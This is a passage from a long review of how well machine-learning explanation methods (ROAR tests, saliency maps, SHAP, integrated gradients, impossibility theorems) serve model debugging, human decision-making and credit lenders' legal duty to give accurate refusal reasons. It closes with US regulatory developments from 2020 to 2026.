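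Networks needed surprisingly few pixels. On the general collection, networks trained with a random 90 per cent of the pixels missing still labelled 63.5 per cent of the photographs correctly, compared with 76.7 per cent for complete photographs. Without retraining on the altered photographs, accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. Most of that drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the pictures, and a researcher who skipped the retraining could easily have mistaken it for proof that the explanation was good.

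Removing the pixels that plain gradients, integrated gradients or Guided Backprop ranked highest did less damage than removing random ones. An edge detector did as well as these three methods or better. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad clearly did better than random selection. Both compute 15 maps from copies of the photograph with noise added. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared values, while VarGrad measures how much the values vary. The original SmoothGrad method, which takes a simple average of the 15 maps, did not help.

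*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) repeated the test on a set of small images. With integrated gradients, Guided Backprop and DeepSHAP (the version of SHAP for neural networks), accuracy held up until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM, which the original experiment had left out, did well.

Its success may be partly due to a fault in ROAR. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023, updated 2026) compared two ways of randomly removing half the pixels from photographs of birds. Retrained networks labelled 71 per cent of the photographs correctly when the missing pixels were scattered, but only 28 per cent when they formed a single rectangle. Neither pattern contains any information about a model, but ROAR would rate the rectangle as by far the better explanation. Blurring a saliency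 map also groups the missing pixels together, and it improved the map's score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

Song and colleagues also proved that a map can score better on ROAR after losing all its information about the model. For example, if only the first pixel of a two-pixel image reveals the correct label, a rule that always highlights that pixel will score perfectly, even for a model that uses only the second. The test partly measures which parts of the data are informative, and the model may not use those parts.

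These results cast doubt on the two methods that won the original experiment, because Hooker and colleagues had noticed that both tended to remove whole objects. They do less to explain away the poor scores of the losing methods, which did worse than random removal.

ROAR is also poorly suited to a legal duty to report the factors that a lender actually used, because it tests newly trained models. Suppose a lender's model relies on income. If a tester removes income and trains a new model, that model may get much the same information from job titles and postcodes, and its accuracy will hardly fall. Income would then be rated unimportant, although it was the reason for the refusals. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that accuracy may not drop until every redundant input is removed.

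The results for each method depend heavily on the test:

| Method | Randomised weights | Remove and retrain | Covering regions, no retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Passed | Worse than random | Weak |
| Integrated gradients | Mixed, but passed with signs kept | Worse than random | Weak |
| Guided Backprop | Failed in 2018, passed on redesigned tasks in 2021 | Worse than random | Strong |
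| Grad-CAM | Passed | Strong in the 2021 repeat | Not compared |
| DeepSHAP | Passed in a 2021 repeat | Weak in the 2021 repeat | Not compared |

### Measuring faithfulness in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have still not agreed on a measure of faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that the published measures can rank the same two explanations differently. (Explanation methods also disagree with one another, which is a separate problem.)

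*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two common measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's output falls when a tester removes the inputs an explanation names, and sufficiency is how far it falls when the tester keeps only those inputs. Suppose a model approves anyone who has either a high income or a guarantor. An applicant has both, but the explanation for her approval names only her income. If the tester removes her income, the model still approves her, so income seems not to matter, but the model also approves her if the tester keeps only her income, so income seems to be the whole reason.

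Some researchers instead check whether the attributions add up to the difference in the model's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that methods designed to add up pass this check trivially. A list that divided an applicant's shortfall equally among all her characteristics, including ones the model ignored, would also pass.

Tests that remove inputs also have to replace them with other values. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that rankings of attribution methods on two popular tests of this kind depend heavily on the replacement values. The choice of reference group raises the same problem. A lender that chose the replacement values could probably make its preferred method look good.

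Most of these experiments used images, whereas lenders' models use tables of facts about people. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) tested attribution methods on tables of artificial data and on two real datasets, one of them about credit. No method was best in all conditions. The paper warns against choosing a method by its reputation, and recommends that software that builds models automatically should let users choose the attribution method and show them how accurate each one has proved. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP on the internal features of a language model. SHAP's scores were moderately related to how much each feature mattered (a correlation of about 0.26) but not to whether the feature pushed the output up or down. If an explanation of a loan refusal got that direction wrong, it could tell an applicant to do the opposite of what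 would help her.

### Finding a fault that nobody suspects

Engineers also use explanations to find out whether a model relies on something it shouldn't. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a model recognised wolves by the snow in the background. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) investigated whether explanations still work when the user doesn't know what the false cue might be.

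Researchers deliberately built faults into models. In a set of hand X-rays, they added a hospital tag to every image of a child before puberty, so a network trained to estimate bone age learned to rely on the tag. They also ran experiments with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and used stripes and a blurred background as other false cues. They counted a model as defective if adding the cue to an image changed the model's answer to the label associated with that cue more than 85 per cent of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10 per cent of the time.

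When an X-ray contained the tag, saliency maps of the defective model highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, their average similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. But maps of the sound model also tended to highlight the tag, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61, although that model ignored it. An engineer who trusted the maps could therefore reject a sound model. For the blurred background, none of the saliency methods gave a reliable warning even when the cue was in the image.

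An engineer who does not suspect a tag may look only at X-rays without one. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that saliency maps of those X-rays would not alert her to the fault. Their numbers are less clear, because the maps from the defective and sound models did differ. For three of the four saliency methods on the hand X-rays, their similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which Adebayo and colleagues classed as weak. But an engineer normally has no sound model for comparison, and a map of an untagged X-ray can't highlight a tag.

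The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a model that identifies dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who saw no explanations gave the defective models a median rating of 4. The median was 3 for people who saw any of three types of explanation, so they were more hesitant but did not reject the models. When the researchers warned people about possible false cues, only the group using TCAV rejected the defective models, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a model relies on a concept the user has chosen, such as stripes.

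*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed another way to score methods on the same task and argued that some of them may be able to reveal an unknown cue after all. The dispute matters for detecting discrimination because an auditor who suspects that a lender's model uses sex can test for that directly, but may depend more on an explanation to find a proxy nobody has thought of. The auditor also cannot assume that the lender is trying to help. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack and colleagues, 2020) and *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji and colleagues, 2019) showed that whoever deploys a biased model can make its explanations look harmless.

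### Whether people notice a model's mistakes

Even a perfectly accurate explanation may not help the person who reads it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a simple weighted sum of either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some people saw its weights and others saw only its predictions, but everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. The explanation could not be unfaithful, because it showed the model's own weights and involved no post-hoc method.

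People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were better at predicting its output. They were no more likely to follow its advice on ordinary apartments, although they would have done better on average by simply accepting it.

The last apartment in the first experiment was chosen to make the model err. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and because the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, its prediction was far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this error less than people who could not, even though the weights showed exactly where it came from. A second experiment, with prices closer to the American average, had the same result.

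Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout, and the other two experiments support this. In the third, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people also received a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and seeing the weights put them at almost no disadvantage.

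The participants were members of the public recruited online, but Kaur and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), found similar problems among data scientists, the people who use these tools most. They observed 11 data scientists using two tools, including SHAP, and surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much or used them wrongly, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. An explanation can therefore be faithful to the model and still leave its reader with a false belief about the model.

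### Explanations that make people accept wrong advice

Early experiments often found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports that those gains appeared only where the AI alone was more accurate than either the person alone or the two together. In such cases, anything that makes people follow the AI's advice more often will improve their results.

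Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and a loan officer overrules it 20 times without any skill at spotting its errors. On average, she will overrule 18 correct answers and 2 wrong ones, which leaves 90 − 18 + 2 = 74 correct decisions. If an explanation persuades her to overrule it only 10 times, she will average 90 − 9 + 1 = 82. Her accuracy rises by 8 points, but she is no better at telling good advice from bad, and any equally persuasive text would have had the same effect.

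Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as the people it advised, on three sets of tasks. People with the AI's help did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not add to this gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared people who received no advice, advice alone, or advice with explanations, and found that advice tended to help but adding explanations did not.

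Later evidence is mostly consistent with these findings. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people had to choose the correct answer. AI advice with explanations improved their performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help. Compared with AI advice alone, in studies with 7,706 participants, the improvement was only 0.09. This means the average person with explanations would outperform about 54 per cent of people who had only the advice, compared with 50 per cent if explanations had no effect.

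Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study for its risk of bias, such as poor randomisation or selective reporting. The benefit of explanations was 0.28 standard deviations in the studies with the highest risk and 0.05 in those with the lowest, and the second figure was not statistically significant. The type of explanation made no clear difference. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11 and counterfactuals −0.02, but the gap could easily be due to chance.

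*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reported an experiment that reproduces the loan officer's problem. When participants received only the AI's overall advice, they correctly followed or overruled it in 61.8 per cent of cases. Written explanations raised this to 63.9 per cent, and adding separate advice for each type of input raised it to 66.9 per cent. But the score rose because participants followed the advice more often, and they did not get better at recognising when it was wrong. Across the experiment, they overruled correct advice in 20.8 per cent of cases and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent, so they introduced more than twice as many errors as they corrected.

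This is a particular concern where the law relies on a person to check the computer. Under the GDPR, someone refused by an automated system can often ask for human intervention. If the reviewer at the bank sees the model's reasons first, those reasons may make the reviewer more confident in a wrong refusal. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* observes that policies depend heavily on human oversight, but that research does not yet show clearly under what conditions it works.

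### Experiments in which explanations helped

Explanations helped in some experiments, though this is not visible in the average in Haag's analysis. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes two experiments in which experts made predictions in their own field and could hand any of them over to an AI. Some first received an explanation of how the AI generally made its predictions. They became better at judging their own ability, so they handed over more predictions and chose better which ones to hand over. They studied this global explanation in advance, whereas most of the disappointing experiments presented an explanation with each piece of advice.

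Explanations can also stop people from accepting wrong advice if they make checking the advice easier than trusting it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) attributes this finding to earlier experiments that treated people as weighing the effort of using an explanation against its benefits. A loan officer who reads that an applicant missed three payments last year can check this in the file. If she reads that "credit behaviour" contributed −0.3 to a score, she has nothing to look up, and accepting the score is less work. Most attributions are closer to the second case, since they give the weight of an input without showing whether that weight is sensible.

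A review of research on overreliance, *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, concludes that explanations can work well in simple, well-structured tasks, but that under time pressure they may make people stick to the AI's view of a problem. Asking people to make their own judgement before they see the advice can reduce this, which fits the third apartment experiment. A bank could do the same in its human reviews at little expense, by having the reviewer assess the application before seeing the model's score and reasons.

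### What lawyers made of credit explanations

Most of these experiments tested people who had to make a decision with an AI's help. A refused applicant instead needs to find an error in a decision already made, contest it or change her circumstances. A counterfactual that doesn't help someone classify cases might still help her, so Haag's result is only weak evidence against the proposal by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell.

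*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the legal setting. The researchers showed legal experts several explanations of a bank's automated credit decision, including SHAP values and examples of similar applicants with a different outcome. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers interviewed six legal professionals. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They did not agree that any one method complied with the GDPR, and they tended to judge compliance by whether an explanation would let a person exercise her rights.

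The study had too few participants to show how common these opinions are among lawyers. Its results are still discouraging, because people who work with the law on automated decisions should find such explanations easier to use than most applicants would. State and colleagues did not test applicants, and the studies in Haag's analysis measured whether people classified cases correctly. Neither the study nor the analysis can show whether someone in Terry Fischl's position would have found the two mistakes in his credit report.

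## Why explanation methods disagree, and what has been proved about their limits

Some of the failures in these experiments come from faults in particular methods, which better software might fix. Others would remain even if every method worked as intended. The methods measure different things, so they can contradict one another without any of them being wrong. Researchers have also proved that some popular attributions are unreliable for questions people often use them to answer. Some critics conclude that companies cannot meet a legal duty to explain with these methods, and others have proposed repairs.

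### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at American technology and finance firms. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. One recalled a loan refusal in which one method counted a bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against. The interviewees minded when methods picked different top factors, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, since the methods use different scales.

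The researchers then compared six methods on data about criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk scores from seven facts, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was generally worse for the loan applicants, who had 20 facts each, and worse still for the news articles. For photographs, it depended on whether the methods scored regions or single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both scored regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which both scored pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

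Explanation methods can disagree even about a model that anyone can read. Suppose a lender gives applicants 2 points for each £10,000 of income and 1 point for each year in their job. One applicant earns £30,000 and has been in her job for 10 years, while the average applicant earns £50,000 and has been in their job for 9 years.

| | Income | Years in job |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +2 | +1 |
| Gradient × input | +6 | +10 |
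| SHAP | −4 | +1 |

The gradient shows how fast the score rises with each input. Multiplying it by the applicant's values shows where her points came from, and SHAP shows how she differs from the average. Every number is correct, but the methods differ on which factor matters most and on whether her income counted for or against her. This probably explains why Krishna and colleagues found that plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the methods in one pair disagreed strongly with those in the other.

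In a further study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations and said which one they would rely on. They often chose a method for its theory or because it was newer (33 per cent), because its explanation matched their intuition (32 per cent), or because they thought LIME and SHAP suited tables of data (23 per cent). Of the 14 who had met such disagreements at work, seven had personal rules for choosing, five had no way to choose, and only two would have measured which explanation was more faithful. The paper's headline figure, that 86 per cent used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, is based on 12 of these 14 people.

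### A theorem about attributions that add up

A refused applicant may want to know whether earning slightly more would raise her score. Suppose that a model uses only income and that she earns £30,000, while the reference applicant earns £50,000. The model gives them 60 and 80 points. SHAP and integrated gradients must both give her income an attribution of −20, because their attributions add up to the difference in scores. But at least two very different models fit these facts, each following straight lines between the incomes shown:

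| Income | £25,000 | £30,000 | £35,000 | £50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's score | 55 | 60 | 65 | 80 |
| Model B's score | 65 | 60 | 55 | 80 |

A small raise would help her under model A and hurt her under model B. She cannot tell from the attribution of −20 which model the lender uses.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, a paper that the journal PNAS published in 2024, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem concerns how a model's output varies with one input, within a chosen range around a person's current value. It has four conditions:

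- The method is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the model's output for the person minus its average output for the reference group.
- The method is linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, every input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.
- Some of the reference group have values outside the chosen range.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to include ones that follow any given pattern inside the range and consist of two straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.

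Now take any two patterns the output might follow inside the range, such as rising and falling. Someone sees only the attribution and has to say which pattern is true. Call her specificity the probability that she says "rising" when the output rises, and her sensitivity the probability that she says "falling" when it falls, each measured on the model that is hardest for her. Then, whatever rule she uses to read the attribution:

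specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The proof uses the method shown in the table. For any pattern inside the range and any number, there is a model that follows the pattern and gives the input that number as its attribution. One can build it by changing the model outside the range until the reference group's average produces the chosen attribution.

"No better than random guessing" refers to this inequality. Someone who ignores the attribution and says "falling" 30 per cent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, which sum to 1. No way of reading the attribution can guarantee a higher total. The guarantee has to cover the worst possible model, which ordinary training might rarely produce, so the result does not mean that half of all attributions mislead.

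Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at typical cases. For a family of simple curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, they proved that the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction for between a quarter and a half of the curves. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and tested whether attributions showed the effect of changing an input by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

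Several questions can still be answered. If the model is linear, attributions recover its behaviour exactly. For a small enough change to an input, the gradient is reliable. Larger changes can be tested by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. In one of the paper's examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model is sensitive to any of 10 inputs, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90 per cent, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. Answering an applicant who asks about one particular raise takes only one run.

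The attribution of −20 also correctly answers a different question: why she scored 20 points less than the reference applicant. An American lender must name the factors that counted but need not say what would happen if they changed. The theorem is therefore a bigger problem for recourse than for the accuracy of the notice.

### What Shapley values leave out

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, had already used a one-feature model to show that a positive attribution can mislead. The model's output is 2 − (x − 1)², and x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the population. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, while the average output is 0, so her attribution is +2. She might conclude that a higher x would raise her output further, but 2 is the maximum, so any change in x would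 lower it.

Shapley values can also hide large differences in how much the output responds to each input. If a model multiplies independent inputs that each average zero, every input gets an equal share of the output, whatever the inputs' values. For inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each input has a Shapley value of ½. But adding 0.1 to the smaller input doubles the output, while adding 0.1 to the larger one raises it by 1 per cent.

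A duplicate data column can also change the shares. In the earlier loan example, approval required both a steady income and a long history. When all four kinds of applicant were equally common, an applicant with neither got −⅛ for each fact. Suppose the lender's data also include the age of her oldest account, which always matches the length of her history. With conditional Shapley values, each of the three facts now gets −1/12, so income's share of the total falls from a half to a third, although the model still makes the same decisions. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could differ for this reason if one listed an extra variable that duplicates a sensitive one.

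*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. Under this definition, a fact is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of facts that guarantees the model's answer whatever the other facts are. The paper shows that a relevant fact can have an exact Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant fact in the same decision has a non-zero value.

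A small invented model shows how this happens. A lender judges applicants with a long credit history by their income and applicants with a short history by their savings. It refuses two people with long histories and low incomes, one of whom has low savings and the other high savings. If all eight combinations of facts are equally common in the reference group, their Shapley values are:

| | Long history | Low income | Savings |
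|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with low savings | 0 | −⅜ | −⅛ |
| Applicant with high savings | −¼ | −⅜ | +⅛ |

The model never used either applicant's savings, because both have long histories. For the applicant with high savings, a long history and a low income already guarantee the refusal, so her savings are irrelevant, but they still get +⅛. The applicant with low savings would probably receive a letter naming her income and savings. The letter would omit her long history, which gets zero, even though it is why the lender judged her by income. It would be hard to argue that this letter reports the factors the lender "actually considered".

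*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that this happens because any group of players may form in a cooperative game, whereas some sets of inputs should not count in explaining a decision. In the example, savings get a value only from comparisons that assign the applicant a short history. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

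An applicant who reads "savings" in her letter will assume that the lender looked at her savings, so a SHAP explanation can mislead her if savings were logically irrelevant to the decision. This holds even if, as a defender of SHAP could fairly reply, the values are correct averages over many comparisons and logical relevance is just another definition of importance.

### Whether a lender can meet its duty with these methods

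Bordt and colleagues turn the disagreement between methods into an argument about law:

1. The law mostly requires explanations where the company and the person it has judged have opposing interests.
2. A complex model has no unique true reason for its decision.
3. The company chooses the explanation method, its settings, the model and the reference data, and each choice can change the explanation.
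4. The company can therefore pick an explanation that suits it, and nobody can show that another one is more correct.

They conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot achieve what the law wants from them in such disputes.

Their main evidence concerns the company's choices. They trained a model that combines decision trees to predict people's incomes from 12 facts about each person, then explained its prediction for one person with four methods: two versions of SHAP, LIME and an attribution based on the counterfactual tool DiCE. The four charts differ markedly. For example, one version of SHAP gives a large role to the first fact in the list, whereas the DiCE-based attribution gives the largest role to the ninth. Counterfactuals leave even more room for choice. With a common black-box model of German credit data, each applicant had more than 100 different counterfactuals.

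Changing the model can also change the reasons, even when it barely affects the decisions. On diabetes data, a linear model and a combination of decision trees made the same prediction in 94 per cent of cases, but SHAP could explain that prediction differently for each model. For a typical applicant in the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. A company could therefore get different reasons by retraining its model, without changing the explanation software.

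The claim that opposing interests shape most legal explanations seems right for an applicant who alleges discrimination, but it is weaker for one who only wants to reapply. In 1976 the Senate committee heard that some lenders had gained profitable customers by giving honest reasons, so lenders' and applicants' interests can partly coincide.

The claim that there is no true reason also has limits. There may be no unique way to divide responsibility for a refusal among twelve facts, but there is a definite answer to whether this applicant would have passed with £4,000 more income. Bordt and colleagues accept that outsiders who can run the model can check some properties of an explanation, but reply that an examiner with that access should ignore the company's explanations and test the model directly for discrimination. This is good advice for a regulator, but it does not help an applicant who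 has only the refusal letter and cannot run the model.

### The "bait and switch"

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, make a related objection that applies even when the company is honest. They argue that lawmakers want the actual reasons for a decision, but that explanation software supplies a simpler model that happens to give the same answer. They call such explanations "insincere-by-design".

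They illustrate this with an imaginary law school that uses a small neural network to judge applicants by their college grades and entrance test scores. A straight line can approximate the network's pass mark near an average applicant, but it becomes inaccurate further away. For a test score of 175, the line gives a minimum grade average of about 3.0, but the network's actual minimum is at least 3.4. The school can draw a different line for each rejected student, but in their example, two rejected students would each have been admitted under the line that explains the other's rejection. If the two compared their explanations, they would see that the school had not applied either rule consistently.

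They also compare the software to a court clerk who has to tell a prisoner why a judge refused him parole. The clerk notices that everyone the judge released that morning had earned a school diploma in prison, and gives the prisoner's lack of one as the reason. The comparison fits best when someone builds a surrogate model only from past decisions, because the clerk can only look for patterns in such decisions. It fits LIME and counterfactual methods less well because they can run the model again on altered facts, which is like asking the judge what she would have decided if the prisoner had a diploma.

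Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, thinks that people mainly need a justification. On this view, a bank may give any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low income, even if the model's decision did not depend on it. Babic and Cohen reply that people plan around the reasons they receive, so a reason that played no part in the decision will mislead them. They add that a judge could give an acceptable reason for every harsh sentence while using that reason only against Black defendants. The law tolerates some insincerity from judges because people may not know their own motives, but the reasons for a simple model's decision can be read directly from the model. Hadfield's standard would also not satisfy the American credit rule.

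Babic and Cohen would not require readable models everywhere, because such models are sometimes less accurate. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes, since the explanations people want may be impossible to extract. Like an audit, a review of outcomes would probably miss a mistake in one person's file.

### Proposed repairs

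Much of the disagreement would disappear if everyone agreed on the question before choosing a method. Kumar and colleagues describe Shapley values as explaining why a person got this output rather than the reference output. A regulator could therefore choose the reference group, such as applicants who barely passed, instead of leaving that choice to lenders. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly advise defining the task first and then looking for a method that solves it directly. Even with a fixed reference group, a lender could still choose between models that make nearly the same decisions, and the explanation would not tell an applicant what to change. To test a proposed change, the lender would have to run the model with it.

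Lenders could also report interactions, such as a need for both a steady income and a long history. This is practical with a few facts, but 20 facts form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so somebody has to decide which ones to mention.

Measures of faithfulness disagree with one another too. If they agreed, they would be a better way than intuition to settle disagreements between explanation methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more, but does not assess the explanations' value. Agreement does not prove that either method is right, though it might help if the training also made the model simpler around each case.

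*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when the inputs are closely correlated. Suppose income and savings rise and fall together, and two equally accurate models rely on different ones. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and savings first for the other, but a stable ranking must give both models the same order. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the pair unranked and is therefore incomplete. The paper suggests disclosing the instability and offers practitioners and regulators a template for doing so. An applicant might then learn that her second and third reasons could have swapped places if the lender had retrained its model, which is honest but gives her little to act on.

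The methods are easiest to defend as debugging tools, and Bordt and colleagues accept this use. An engineer who wants to improve a model has no reason to choose an explanation that makes it look good, and she can run several methods and investigate where they disagree. If one method suggests that the model relies on postcodes, she can change the postcodes and see whether the decisions change.

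## American credit regulators and explanation tools, 2020 to 2026

American lenders must give accurate reasons when they refuse credit, but Regulation B contains no test of accuracy. This mattered little for scorecards, since anyone with the table of points can work out where an applicant lost points. It became a problem when lenders began using models with hundreds of inputs and needed software to find the reasons. Between 2020 and 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) welcomed such software, then warned lenders about it, and then withdrew the warning.

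### From welcome to warning

The CFPB set out its early position in *Innovation spotlight*, a 2020 blog post. About 26 million American adults had no record at the national credit bureaus, and another 19 million had too little on file for a widely used score. The CFPB hoped that machine learning would let lenders assess some of them, but worried that uncertainty about the rules was holding lenders back. It pointed out that the rules were flexible, since lenders can write their own reasons and need not explain how a factor counted. It wrote that new explanation tools held "great promise".

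The same post listed three questions the bureau wanted to explore with industry: how to choose the principal reasons, since the official examples dated from 1982; how accurate explanation methods are, particularly for deep learning and other complex models; and how to word reasons so that they are both true to the model and understandable. The bureau invited companies to test ideas under programmes that offered some legal protection, and thought the results might support a change to the regulation. It was therefore encouraging lenders to use the tools before their accuracy was settled.

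Two years later the bureau took a harder line in CFPB Circular 2022-03. It concluded that a lender may not use a complex model if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that a lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence. In the first endnote, the bureau wrote that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximations, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". It also put a notice at the top of the 2020 post, calling the post an incomplete description of the law.

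On a strict reading, the endnote ruled out any black-box model whose explanations the lender could not check. But the bureau did not say how to check them or how much error was acceptable. A lender could decide for itself what counted as validation, and one that compared its reasons with a loan officer's intuition might have thought it had done enough.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB rejected the use of sample-form reasons, such as "length of employment", when they are too general to convey the actual reason. The Fifth Circuit had made the same objection to the letter sent to Terry Fischl forty years earlier. Complex models make the problem worse because the lender has to reduce hundreds of narrow variables to a few familiar phrases, and even a perfectly accurate explanation tool would not help with that step.

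### The withdrawals of 2025 and the rules of 2026

On 12 May 2025 the bureau withdrew both circulars in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both. The notice covered 67 documents and gave the same reasons for all of them. The bureau now wanted to issue guidance only when it was necessary and would make compliance easier. It was also cutting its enforcement to what statutes required, and it thought nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding guidance. It said much of its past guidance had gone beyond the law, but did not identify any error in either circular. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* also notes that the bureau did not dispute the documents' conclusions.

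A court could still reach the 2022 circular's main conclusion without relying on the circular, because the statute requires specific reasons, the official interpretations require accurate ones, and neither makes an exception for complicated technology. NCLC (2025) advises consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in lawsuits. The endnote is harder to replace because, although a lawyer can argue that a duty to be accurate implies a duty to check, the regulator no longer supports that argument.

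The bureau has also cut back Regulation B. In October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued it for eliminating or narrowing three longstanding protections in the regulation (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Congress wrote the duty to give specific reasons into the statute, so the bureau cannot remove it by changing the regulation. The wording about accuracy is less protected because it is in the official interpretations, which the bureau can rewrite.

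In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies relaxed federal guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance that had led some financial firms to use explanation methods. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional AI models but not generative ones, and mentions "interpretability measures" as one possible way to assess a model whose theory is hard to evaluate. It also advises banks to validate models they buy from vendors, even when the vendor keeps the code secret. Examiners will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act against violations of the law and unsafe practices.

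In late 2026, state banking regulators also described how their examiners may assess AI, as the news site PYMNTS reported in *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, was giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

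Colorado has chosen a remedy that depends less on explanation tools. From 1 January 2027, banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). Fischl could have found both mistakes in his file this way, even if GMAC had given him a false reason. But a customer whose bank uses several hundred variables will have a lot to read, and the data alone will not show her which items counted against her.

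### An independent test of the tools

While the bureau was issuing its circulars, the non-profit FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford tested the kind of software the circulars addressed. They published their results in 2022 and updated them in July 2023. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) covers products from seven companies (Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI) and free versions of LIME and SHAP that the researchers ran themselves. The funders included JPMorgan Chase and a Mastercard foundation, and lenders would benefit from a finding that the tools work, but the published results include many failures.

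The researchers used credit bureau records of people who had applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012 to build four models that predicted who would default within two years. A logistic regression and a small neural network each used 44 variables, while a larger neural network and XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees, each used 652. Four of the companies added six models of their own. The complex models predicted better. Given one person who defaulted and one who did not, XGBoost rated the defaulter as the greater risk 87 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for the logistic regression.

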